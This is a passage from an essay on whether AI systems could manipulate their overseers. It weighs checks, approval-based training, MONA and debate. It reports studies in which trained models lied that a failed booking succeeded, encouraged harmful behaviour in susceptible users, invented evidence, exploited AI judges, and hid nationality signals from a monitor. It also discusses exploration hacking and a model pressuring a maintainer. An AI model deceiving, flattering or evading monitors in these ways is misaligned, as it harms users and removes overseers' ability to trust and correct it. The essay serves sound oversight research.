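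Zhang and colleagues also compare small checks with one complete review. In their example, a system claims to have multiplied two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. A person could redo the whole calculation, or run five quick random tests that each catch a wrong answer at least half the time. Given the assumed difficulty of each job, the complete review lets through up to 6.2% of false claims, and the five tests let through up to 3.3%. The tests do slightly worse on true claims, accepting at least 91% of them compared with 94%. The comparison depends heavily on the assumptions, since halving the assumed difficulty of the complete review makes it good enough too.

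Persuasion can still matter through its effect on c. The limit holds only if the value of c is right for every possible system and after every possible conversation, including one in which all the answers are accurate but laid out so that the person is likely to make a mistake. Measuring how often volunteers get the checks right on average doesn't establish this. But c can fall quite far before the limit becomes weak. If a system confuses the person so badly that she runs only half the checks correctly, a false claim still survives 20 rounds with probability at most 1 in 315. If she gets only one check in ten right, the limit rises to 36%.

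Nobody has yet measured c with people. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, but the questioner had no set checks or fixed standard for accepting an answer. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to difficult science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% to 9% of them. On a harder set of questions, where Sonnet gave its own answers, Haiku accepted 32% of the false answers unchanged but only 25% of the true ones. Probing questions therefore can't replace a check with a known chance of catching a lie.

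### Skipped checks and questions without a check

None of these limits helps if the system talks the person out of running the check. It could say that the check is broken, that the matter is urgent, or that she has run the same check 200 times and never found anything. The last claim might be true. A computer program could run the graph test without getting bored or flattered, but somebody still has to decide to use it and act on its result.

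Most questions that overseers face have no such check. Zhang and colleagues limit their guarantees to claims that are definitely true or false and that a person can test in small pieces, which excludes contested judgements and questions about how a program behaves on every possible input. Even a suitable claim may allow only weak tests. In their example, a conference schedule has 100 requirements, any one of which might be broken. With c = 0.9, a person checking requirements at random needs 332 successful checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule down to 5%, so going through the whole list once would be quicker.

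The engineer didn't even have a complete list, so she could have checked every claim she was given about step 31 and still missed the backup's starting time. A computer-checked proof that a plan meets its specification would also miss the starting time if nobody had included it in the specification.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, try to extend interactive proofs to tasks that depend on human judgement, such as reviewing a long contract. They treat the task as a computation that sometimes needs a person to answer a question, and look for procedures that need only a few of those answers. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such procedure works for every task. If the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to check them all. Debate avoids this problem by adding a second prover.

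Chen and colleagues find that one prover is enough if changing a small fraction of the answers would not change the final result. In one version, a task that tolerates twice as many wrong answers needs about half as many human judgements. That version assumes the prover has limited computing power. Other versions also work against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the checker has to do more work. None of them suits the power-grid plan well, because one bad step out of forty can cause the blackout. These procedures also treat the human answers as correct, so if the system has misled the people who give them, the checker will confirm the wrong result.

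### Premise 1 after these results

Premise 1, that a winning message always exists, is true in the graph test even when the system's claim is false. For any 20 coin flips, one sequence of 20 answers passes, and a system that happened to send it would win. But however intelligent it is, the system cannot work out which sequence that is, so the objection fails at premise 2 instead. Similarly, the evidence for an unsafe plan will occasionally satisfy the sceptical overseer with her threshold of 0.95, but for at most one unsafe plan in 171 if she allows properly for how the system selects evidence.

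Premise 1 holds much better for an overseer who accepts selected facts at face value, or who thinks that ten copies of a model are ten independent witnesses. How far it holds depends on how the overseer judges, so it is not a general truth about minds.

Some message might still make her abandon her way of judging, as believers in unbounded persuasion can reply, but she can make such a message hard to deliver. In the graph test, the system has to choose between two words, and nobody seriously expects either word to have that effect. Messages the system sent her earlier, while it was helping with something else, are a bigger worry. That is a reason for people who don't work with the system to choose which checks to run before it submits its plan.

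Nobody had a check of this kind for step 31, so the engineer had to rely on her own judgement of what she read. These results don't answer the weak version of the objection in her case. They do show that the strong version does not hold for every possible overseer, because one who follows a sound procedure can limit a persuader of any ability.

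## Whether the system must already be misaligned

Overseers have no sound procedure for checking most of the questions they face, so it matters a good deal whether a system would use a misleading message if one were available. According to Premise 3, it would. Sceptics can answer with a dilemma. If the system already wants to deceive its overseer, it was misaligned before it wrote anything, and persuasion is only one of many things it might do. If it doesn't, it has no reason to look for a misleading message, however many exist.

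The first half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks because oversight exists partly to catch misaligned systems. A scheme that fails only against those systems still fails when people need it most. The second half wrongly assumes that a system sends misleading messages only when it wants to mislead.

### Where a misleading answer can come from

When the engineer asked about the manual backup, the system's answer left out how long the backup takes to start. That omission could have come about in at least three ways.

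The system may already have aimed to get the alarm turned off for reasons of its own, predicted that the starting time would worry her, and withheld that detail. People usually imagine this case, and here the objection does assume misalignment.

Training may instead have taught the system to leave such things out if raters gave slightly higher scores to answers that raised no new worries, much as it can teach flattery. Learning to do this doesn't require the system to model what the rater is thinking.

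Or the answer may have come from a search. Suppose the system drafts many answers, with no tendency to mislead, and a program sends whichever draft a model of the engineer would rate highest. If one draft in 10,000 is badly misleading and would also get the top rating, the chance that n drafts include at least one like it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

That is about 1% for 100 drafts, 63% for 10,000, and more than 99.99% for 100,000. The search does not make the system more deceptive, and nobody intended the result. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a small search of this kind when they sent the most persuasive of 12 candidate replies.

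*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that the "adversary" that exploits an evaluator may simply be stochastic gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment that trains a neural network. The adversary also need not be more capable than the system it exploits. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. So an overseer who knows more than the system may still be vulnerable to a search that targets her mistakes.

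### What training for approval teaches

Approval-based training is the most important case for premise 3, because it could create a motive where there was none. In the best-known experiment with human evaluators, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs, with rewards meant to imitate human judgement. They then paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

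| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three set-ups. The story questions had two possible answers, so evaluators who were wrong 58.5% of the time did worse than chance. The trained models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. Their programs were harder to read and, even when incorrect, passed the few simple tests that people tend to write.

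These figures need a large qualification. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never received the stories, so they could not recognise a right answer. Since the system could seldom find one either, training could improve little besides persuasiveness.

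When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, it did little better than guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. This suggests that the original result was fragile. However, they reran only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators. They also don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

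The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, where a correct answer is usually one good way to please a rater. It may be better evidence about questions that neither the system nor the rater can settle. The people in the experiment did still approve more wrong answers, even though nobody had trained the models on their verdicts.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training an assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by language models. (Carroll also co-wrote the critique.) In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, which the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through.

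In a therapy-like setting, the researchers made only 2% of users willing to reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between it and the original model. Adding safety examples did not help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

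Simulated users may be easier to please with bad behaviour than real ones, and Williams and colleagues designed some of theirs to be. They also point out that paid raters are safer than users, because a model normally knows nothing about the rater who will score its answer and so can learn only the mistakes that raters have in common. An engineer who works with the same system every day is more like a user. If a company trains the system on her ratings and lets it identify her, it can learn her particular weaknesses.

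Two experiments from 2026 found similar effects with AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its final answer correct. As training went on, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model was learning which wrong answers the judge would accept. Adding a critic that argued against each solution reduced the problem, though a critic with no word limit also learned to exploit the judge.

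In another of their experiments, the researchers instructed the model to be misaligned, but training still made it more accurate. Rewards can therefore weaken a bad aim as well as create one, at least when the aim is as shallow as an instruction and the judge is good enough. With a weaker judge and no critic, the same model soon learned to exploit the judge.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained models to play prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and rewarded them for raising an AI juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims the models invented. When the juror started out 10% sure of guilt, the smaller model raised that figure by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards, to about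 96%. Invented claims rose with training from about one per case to more than six.

Logical argument also went with larger shifts in belief, as did misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to change their mind. The reward therefore did not specifically favour dishonesty, but nothing in training favoured honest methods either. Training also produced more fabrication against the sceptical juror than against a neutral one. This is awkward for overseers because scepticism during training may just raise the reward for making things up, even though it limits a persuader when the listener takes into account how the evidence reached her.

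This was not ordinary approval-based training, because the prosecutor's only job was to secure a conviction. But much useful work involves persuasion, such as negotiating a price, and a developer might well reward a system for succeeding at it.

### Whether anybody meant it

Williams and colleagues let some of their trained models reason in private before answering. The models almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's own good, even where the researchers had made that very hard. Quite often their reasoning also showed a willingness to manipulate people for their own benefit. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and compare it to people arguing themselves into what they already want. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer.

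Wei and colleagues tested this more directly in the prosecutor experiment by asking the models whether claims they had invented were true. The longer a model had trained, the more often it accepted an invention as fact, even though a model at any fixed stage could more easily spot inventions from later in training. The models also did worse when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked the question on its own. So some inventions were lies and others were mistakes. Teaching the models to recognise inventions did not reliably make them more honest.

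A system can come to believe the claims it uses to persuade, roughly as people do. This weakens any plan to protect overseers by asking the system whether it is being honest. Checks for deceptive intent will also miss some of the messages that training has made persuasive.

A habit of misleading people might later turn into an aim. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during training later misbehaved on unrelated tasks too. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute followed this up in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and found some of the same effect outside a company's own training. If this is how it works, a system that begins with no wish to deceive anyone could learn that misleading answers score well and end up with aims its overseers would reject.

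### Arthur, Hugh and the brainwashing objection

In 2014, before he helped propose debate, Paul Christiano described an agent that was supposed to have no reason to mislead its overseer. He called the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh in his essay, which the alignment reference site Arbital hosts under the title *Approval directed agents*. Arthur predicts how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Hugh seldom has to rate anything, so he can oversee many Arthurs at once.

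Suppose Arthur considers deceiving Hugh. Hugh would like the results, since the deception would make everything look fine, but he would hate the plan if he considered it now. Arthur therefore doesn't deceive him. The drawback is that Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to Hugh, so in chess Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good.

One critic imagined building Arthur with unlimited computing power and a perfect scan of Hugh. A simulated Hugh reads a description of each possible action and turns a dial to show his approval, and the computer takes the action with the highest reading. The critic argued that the search would find a description that brainwashes Hugh into turning the dial all the way up. This is the pure search case, because no part of the set-up has the goal of brainwashing anyone.

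One reply was to keep Hugh more capable than whatever proposes the actions, which is what amplification tries to do. But Christiano accepted that a long enough search would find actions that Hugh misjudges, even if a stupid process proposed them. Searching over single actions would at least leave less room for brainwashing than searching over long sequences.

Another reply was that the winning sequence does its damage when Hugh reads the description, and need not do any when Arthur carries it out. The sequence might be a meaningless string of movements whose description happens to hypnotise the reader. This reply has some merit, because the description Hugh reads has to describe the action, so the search can't attach a hypnotic text to just any harmful plan. But an overseer loses this protection if the system writes its own case for each plan, as it did for step 31, because it can then write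 any number of different arguments for the same plan.

Christiano's more ambitious answer was that Arthur's inner workings should also be approval-directed, so that Arthur would take each step of his thinking because Hugh would approve of it. Hugh would not approve of a line of thought that looks for mistakes in his ratings, so Arthur would not follow it. In Christiano's phrase, tricking Hugh does not lead to "approval for approved reasons". One reader objected that this only moves Hugh's errors to the individual steps of reasoning, which he can also misjudge. Christiano later said that this point is not really relevant to AI built with current methods, which give developers little control over the individual steps of a system's thinking.

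It also matters whether the system compares the ratings Hugh would give in the same mood. Suppose that sending message X would make Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but that in any given mood he rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. A simple reward-seeker sends X, because it ends up with a rating 0.1 higher than it would get from Y. Arthur chooses Y, because he compares how Hugh would rate the two actions in the same mood.

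A stronger message causes more trouble. Say that Hugh rates leaving him alone at 0.8 and hacking his mind at 0, while a hacked Hugh would rate leaving him alone at 0 and hacking at 1. If Arthur thinks that the rater is already hacked with probability h, his predicted ratings are

- 0.8 × (1 − h) for leaving Hugh alone
- h for hacking him.

Arthur does not hack Hugh as long as h is below about 0.44. But h depends partly on what Arthur expects himself to do, so believing that he will hack Hugh could lead him to do it. Christiano relied more on two other precautions. One is to give Arthur only a few small actions to choose from. The other is to define the rating as the one Hugh would give if the action had not happened, so hacking scores 0 whatever Arthur expects. A company could imitate this by taking its ratings from people who have not read the message that might fool them.

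### Pride as a model

Steven Byrnes returned to the idea in 2026, in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. IDA is a training method based on amplification, and he thinks it will never produce very powerful systems. He borrows a comparison from the researcher Abram Demski. An AI whose goal is a high score from its scoring program will rewrite the program, but an AI that uses its current program to judge plans will usually reject a plan to rewrite it. Similarly, an AI that uses the current human to judge plans will usually reject a plan to brainwash that human.

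Byrnes sees two difficulties. A real person can't inspect the billions or trillions of small plans that such a system would consider, so the system needs a learned imitation of the person, and the imitation may be wrong. And if the system is designing future technology, even a perfect imitation of today's overseer won't understand the plans it is judging.

Byrnes finds some encouragement in human pride. Someone who admires an honest friend would love the friend's praise, but would usually feel bad about winning it with a lie. They imagine the friend disapproving while they are still planning the lie, even if the real friend would never find out. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a generally intelligent mind can work this way. But he says that such a person may still lie if other motives are stronger, and that he has no plan for building a safe AI on this basis.

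A commenter on his post asked what would correct the imagined friend if his opinions drifted away from what is actually good. I think this is the harder problem for an AI too, because the imitation is itself an evaluator. If the imitation wrongly approves one plan in every million, a system that considers a billion plans will find about a thousand bad plans that the imitation approves.

### What MONA removes

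MONA, or "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), is a Google DeepMind method that applies part of Christiano's idea to ordinary language models. It is designed to stop systems from learning multi-step plans to mislead an overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its own reward and the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward plus the overseer's forecast of how useful it will be.

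Suppose an honest answer gets a rating of 7, while a flattering answer gets a 6 but puts the rater in a good mood, which adds half a point to each of the next ten ratings. Ordinary training credits the flattering answer with 11 and the honest one with 7, so it teaches flattery. MONA counts only the immediate ratings of 6 and 7, so it teaches honesty. But if the flattering answer immediately gets an 8, MONA also teaches flattery.

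Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under MONA, a system has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the current rating. Their example is making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. Slowly winning the politician's trust would earn nothing extra under MONA, but the misleading answer about the backup could still earn a higher score immediately.

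They tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but far too easy. In another, a simple grid world, an agent learned to block a camera to score twice. MONA prevented both behaviors.

The remaining experiment comes closest to misleading an overseer. A model summarised loan applications and then used its own summaries to accept or reject them, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one and to base its decisions on that tone, and the monitor detected almost none of this.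 With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

The protection disappears if the overseer bases approval on results. When the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the loan decisions and rewarded summaries that led to good ones, the hidden signals came back. They also note that letting a system explain its action before the overseer rates it can make one-step tricks more likely. But an overseer may need the explanation to understand the plan at all.

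MONA has other limitations. A system trained this way will rarely learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognize as good, such as the move that baffled experts in AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. Each step must also be small enough that the overseer can judge it and that it can't do serious harm by itself. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. MONA also does not stop a system that has acquired a prior aim in some other way, because it only removes an incentive.

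### Designing a system that does not look

Yudkowsky answers premise 3 by arguing that people should not build the kind of system it describes. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states the rule as "By design, the human operators and the AGI should never come into conflict." If a computation searches for a way to outwit its operators, the design has already failed, even if the search finds nothing. One of the page's examples is an AI that looks for ways out of its box and might persuade its operators to release it.

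On this view, the engineer's ability to resist a superhuman persuader is a backup, not the first thing to ask about. It is like the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build even though they don't expect the core to melt. A company should still have reviewers, but if they catch the system trying to manipulate them, the company should be very surprised and find out which of its assumptions was wrong.

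Arbital calls the question of how to implement the principle a major open problem. Suppose that developers make an AI want to shut down whenever its operators want it to. If shutting down would interrupt its work, the AI has a reason to stop them from wanting it to shut down. An ordinary task and an incomplete safeguard then lead to persuasion, without hostility towards anyone.

Approval-based training also conflicts with the principle, because it can find misleading answers. Any selection by a fallible judge has this problem to some extent, so nobody can follow the principle perfectly while still selecting outputs by human judgement. The principle is probably more useful as a reason to reduce the pressure on the judge.

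It also counts against the obvious fix, penalising every manipulative message the checker catches. Wei and colleagues got their best results by combining such penalties with instructions and honest examples, so penalties can help, but they affect only the manipulation that the checker notices. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. The booking assistant that switched from lying to discouraging travel is a fairly clear example of this problem.

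### How strongly each scheme rewards exploiting its evaluator

FAR.AI's article rates several approaches by a system's ability to exploit its evaluator and how much it would gain by doing so. It calls the evaluator a helper and mostly discusses AI helpers, though it notes that a system may also learn to trick the human behind them. The ratings are the researchers' subjective judgements.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the evaluator | Incentive to do so | Overall risk |
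|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned model of human ratings | Medium | High | High |
| Debate and similar schemes | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools used only for auditing | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is high in the first two rows because the evaluator's verdict is the reward. A system that imitates people gains nothing by impressing a judge, but imitation also keeps it from becoming much better than people. Amplification by imitation tries to get past this limit by letting a system ask copies of itself smaller questions. The system has little reason to ask questions that would make the copies fail. But it may know their weaknesses very well, and one bad answer could spread through the rest of the work.

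Auditing appears safer because the audit does not train the system. It still exerts some pressure if developers discard each version that fails and try again until one passes, because they are then searching among systems instead of drafts. MONA was published after the table and would not fit neatly into one row, since it removes the incentive to mislead the evaluator later but keeps the incentive to mislead it now.

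These differences determine how much the persuasion objection has to assume. If a reviewer sees a plan once and has no influence on training or selection, the objection assumes a system that already has a reason to mislead her. If the system is trained on approval, the objection assumes only that raters make predictable mistakes and that there is enough training for the system to find them. In that case, the objection describes one way a system could become misaligned. In a search over many drafts, the objection doesn't require the system to be misaligned at any point.

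The engineer could not tell from the answer about the backup which of these had happened. The cause of the July 2026 incident, in which a model pressured a software maintainer, is similarly unclear. But the company could investigate. If the version of the system from before approval-based training mentions the starting time, training is the likely cause. If the system nearly always mentions it and only the chosen draft did not, the likely cause is the search. If the system keeps omitting the time even when honesty would earn a better rating, a prior aim becomes much more plausible, though a system with such an aim might also behave well whenever it suspected a test.

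## Debate: whether an opponent can expose manipulation

The engineer's only source of information about the manual backup was the system whose plan she was checking. Debate would have added a second AI system, as capable as the first, that was rewarded for showing her what was wrong with the first system's answer about the backup. The second system could have done that in one sentence about how long the backup takes to start.

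This is debate's answer to premise 4, the claim that every oversight scheme exposes an overseer to messages that would get her to approve a bad output. The judge in a debate does read messages designed to persuade her, but she hears both sides before she decides. A trick therefore works only if it still persuades her after a reply from an opponent who gains by exposing it.

### How the game works

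Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a zero-sum game between two debaters. Both see a question and state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads everything and picks a winner, perhaps after being told to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. A system learns by playing both sides against itself, as the best Go programs did, and after training it can answer questions without debating.

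Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses a choice of holiday to show how a short debate can settle a question with many sides. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They can leave out other considerations, such as the beaches, because each debater picks the point that its opponent will find hardest to answer.

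In another example, eloquence hardly matters. A debater claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't repeat the count, but she can ask for separate counts for the lower and upper halves. If the total is wrong, either the two counts don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent identifies a half with a wrong count. The debater then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 30 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

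Irving and colleagues also prove a general result for a judge that is a fast computer program instead of a person. A single speaker can convince such a judge of the answer to any problem in the class NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. Two perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe to be a much larger class. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. The gain comes from the opponent's right to reply. With one speaker, the question is whether some message x makes the judge say yes. With two, it is whether

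there is a message x such that, for every reply y, the judge says yes.

Premise 1 of the persuasion objection guarantees only a message of the first kind. But the proof assumes that the judge runs correctly whatever she reads, which the objection denies.

The paper also reports a small experiment with an image classifier, which correctly named a handwritten digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. Two programs that could see the whole image then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the dishonest one could win by getting the classifier to name any wrong digit. Neither program could misreport a pixel, so the experiment tested selective evidence, which is also what misled the engineer.

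### Why neither debater has to lie

In debate, the two debaters choose what to argue and can both give the same answer, unlike in court, where somebody has to defend the guilty. If the truth is easier to defend, a debater that gives a false answer will lose to one that gives the true answer, so both should learn to tell the truth.

A debater can also win by refuting just one of its opponent's claims, however good the others are, so a persuasive system can't hide one misleading claim among twenty sound ones. Irving and colleagues worry that judges will find this rule unnatural. A judge might still believe an emotional point after the opponent has shown that a duller one was misleading.

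The same incentive works against honesty when a falsehood is easier to defend than to refute. People tend to accept weak arguments for things they already believe. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the opponent's rebuttal may depend on facts that both debaters know but the judge rejects. The debaters also have to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Using the same network for both sides meets this requirement.

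### A message that works like a software exploit

A reply can correct a false belief, but it can't undo some attacks on computers. In a buffer overflow, a program sets aside space for, say, 100 characters and an attacker sends 200. The extra characters overwrite part of the program's memory, and the computer may then carry out the attacker's instructions. Sending a correction afterwards is useless because the program that should read it no longer works as designed. If a message did this to a judge, the opponent's reply would come too late to help.

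A milder version needs only ordinary persuasion. Cult leaders often warn their followers that outsiders will lie about them, which gives followers a reason to dismiss the outsiders' arguments in advance.

Irving and colleagues accept that a strong enough misaligned system might talk a person into something dangerous, but they doubt that one short sentence could do it. They would therefore keep the debaters' statements short, so that an attack takes several and the opponent can point it out before it is complete. If an attack takes five statements and each of the opponent's four interruptions has a 50% chance of stopping it, the attack succeeds one time in 16. This assumes that a half-finished attack doesn't weaken the next interruption, which is doubtful. Short statements also make it harder to explain anything complicated.

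Debaters might also need practice at exposing attacks. If both become honest early in training, they may lose the ability to spot lies, and then whichever starts lying again will win for a while. Training each debater against older versions of its opponent, some of which still lie, might prevent this. Another possible remedy is to let each debater see the other's internal computations from the previous turn. Irving and colleagues expect this to make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

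A more cautious design would let the opponent object to a statement before the judge reads it. Someone would still have to rule on the objection, preferably someone other than the judge it is meant to protect.

### Two debaters who both manipulate

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a sketch of a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One commenter doubted that two superhuman debaters would end up explaining subtle truths to the judge, and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" instead.

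If both debaters manipulated the judge, the verdicts would be less reliable but not worthless. Suppose that being right gives a debater a one-point advantage with the judge, and that the difference between the two debaters' manipulation follows a bell curve centred on zero. If the standard deviation is 1, the honest side wins 84% of debates. If both sides manipulate harder and the standard deviation rises to 5, the honest side wins only 58%. Using the same network for both sides makes them equal on average, but on a particular question the false answer may suit the judge's prejudices.

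One of the sketch's writers replied that they were also unsure how this would turn out. They thought a debate that keeps narrowing to a single disputed point would favour honesty, because a debater can then lose on one inconsistency or manipulative move.

The debaters could also cooperate by not exposing each other's tricks. Each would be giving up an easy win, so training should end this cooperation, as long as at least one debater sometimes tries exposing the other. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a system deliberately avoids a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it. The sketch requires evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards in this way, and UK AISI says that nobody yet knows how to get that evidence.

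Rewarding both debaters for honesty may not be safer than setting them against each other. The trainers have no independent test of honesty, so the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

A dishonest debater can also win without psychologically manipulating the judge, by using an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a realistic amount of time. Suppose the debater presents 1,000 steps leading to a false conclusion, and one step is wrong. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but not know which step is wrong. If it picks one at random, it has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. The judge can't take its word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

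UK AISI bases its sketch on a newer format, prover-estimator debate, which is meant to stop a debater from winning with an argument whose flaw is hard to find. One debater breaks its case into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability that each is true instead of having to find the flaw. If the second debater is 99.9% sure of each claim in an argument made of 1,000 claims, and mistakes are independent, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being sound.

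But at 99.99% per step, that chance would be 90%. Changing each estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point reverses the conclusion. The new format works only for questions where such small changes don't change the conclusion, a condition called stability. It gives no answer to other questions, which is safe but not useful. It is unclear how many important questions are stable. The format also doesn't catch a debater that uses one word in two senses in different parts of its argument.

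### What the safety case needs from people

Even with perfect debaters, the sketch depends on what UK AISI calls "good human input", meaning that judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they will face. The main worry is that they will make systematic mistakes, including ones that debaters cause by playing on the judges' biases or emotions.

A model that imitates human judges would judge most of the debates, so the developer has to show that the humans' judgements are not too far from the truth in any consistent direction, and that the model's judgements are not too far from the humans'. Trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, could support the first claim. But someone who judges mathematics well may judge research plans badly, and nobody knows how much systematic error is acceptable.

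UK AISI expects this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. It is tentatively optimistic about better tools, carefully chosen judges, and letting debaters block the kinds of claim that people usually get wrong. A commenter worried that debaters might, deliberately or not, push judges into questions unlike any they had considered, where their judgement is confused or easy to manipulate. One of the writers broadly agreed and hoped to design debates that report uncertainty when this happens.

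The sketch is also limited to a system that is not extremely superhuman and that works inside an AI company, on research where a small number of mistakes could not cause a disaster. It does not cover the power-grid plan, because a few mistakes there could be disastrous.

### The early experiments and a study of disputed claims

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters had read a text that the judges could not see. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found the same for debates between language models, and also found that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

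Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text, which suggests that the debaters helped partly by finding quotations. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave weaker AI judges tasks with no hidden text, and debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about it and half with sceptical ones. Each judge rated factual claims as true or false before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant. The consultancy results below are split by whether the consultant was right.

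| Whom the judge heard | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant arguing for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Two debaters | 448 | 63% | 70% |

A lone adviser arguing for the wrong answer lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. In the debates, one side always argued for the wrong answer too, yet accuracy rose. This is some of the best evidence that an opponent protects people from one-sided persuasion, although nobody had trained these debaters to win.

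Adding an opponent also has a drawback, since judges did best with a lone consultant who was right. By these figures, debate beats a lone consultant only if the consultant is right less than about 70% of the time. That assumes judges would respond the same way if they knew how often the consultant was right.

### When the system is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 participants that the model was usually, but not always, right. The participants answered difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. All of them could question a chatbot, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. There were no rebuttals, so this was not a full debate.

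Reading both sides had no clear overall benefit. People who read both sides were 73% correct in the end and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 75%. But those who read both sides deferred to the model less. Talking to it multiplied their odds on its preferred answer by about 2.9, compared with about 5 for the other group. They were also more accurate on questions where the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

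An engineer whose system has produced 200 good plans is in a similar position. A second opinion will hardly improve her average accuracy, because agreeing with the system is nearly always right. She needs the second opinion for the rare bad plan, so average accuracy is a poor way to decide whether an opponent is worth having. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in an AI system's answers, including the wrong ones, after researching them online.

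### Critics for AI judges

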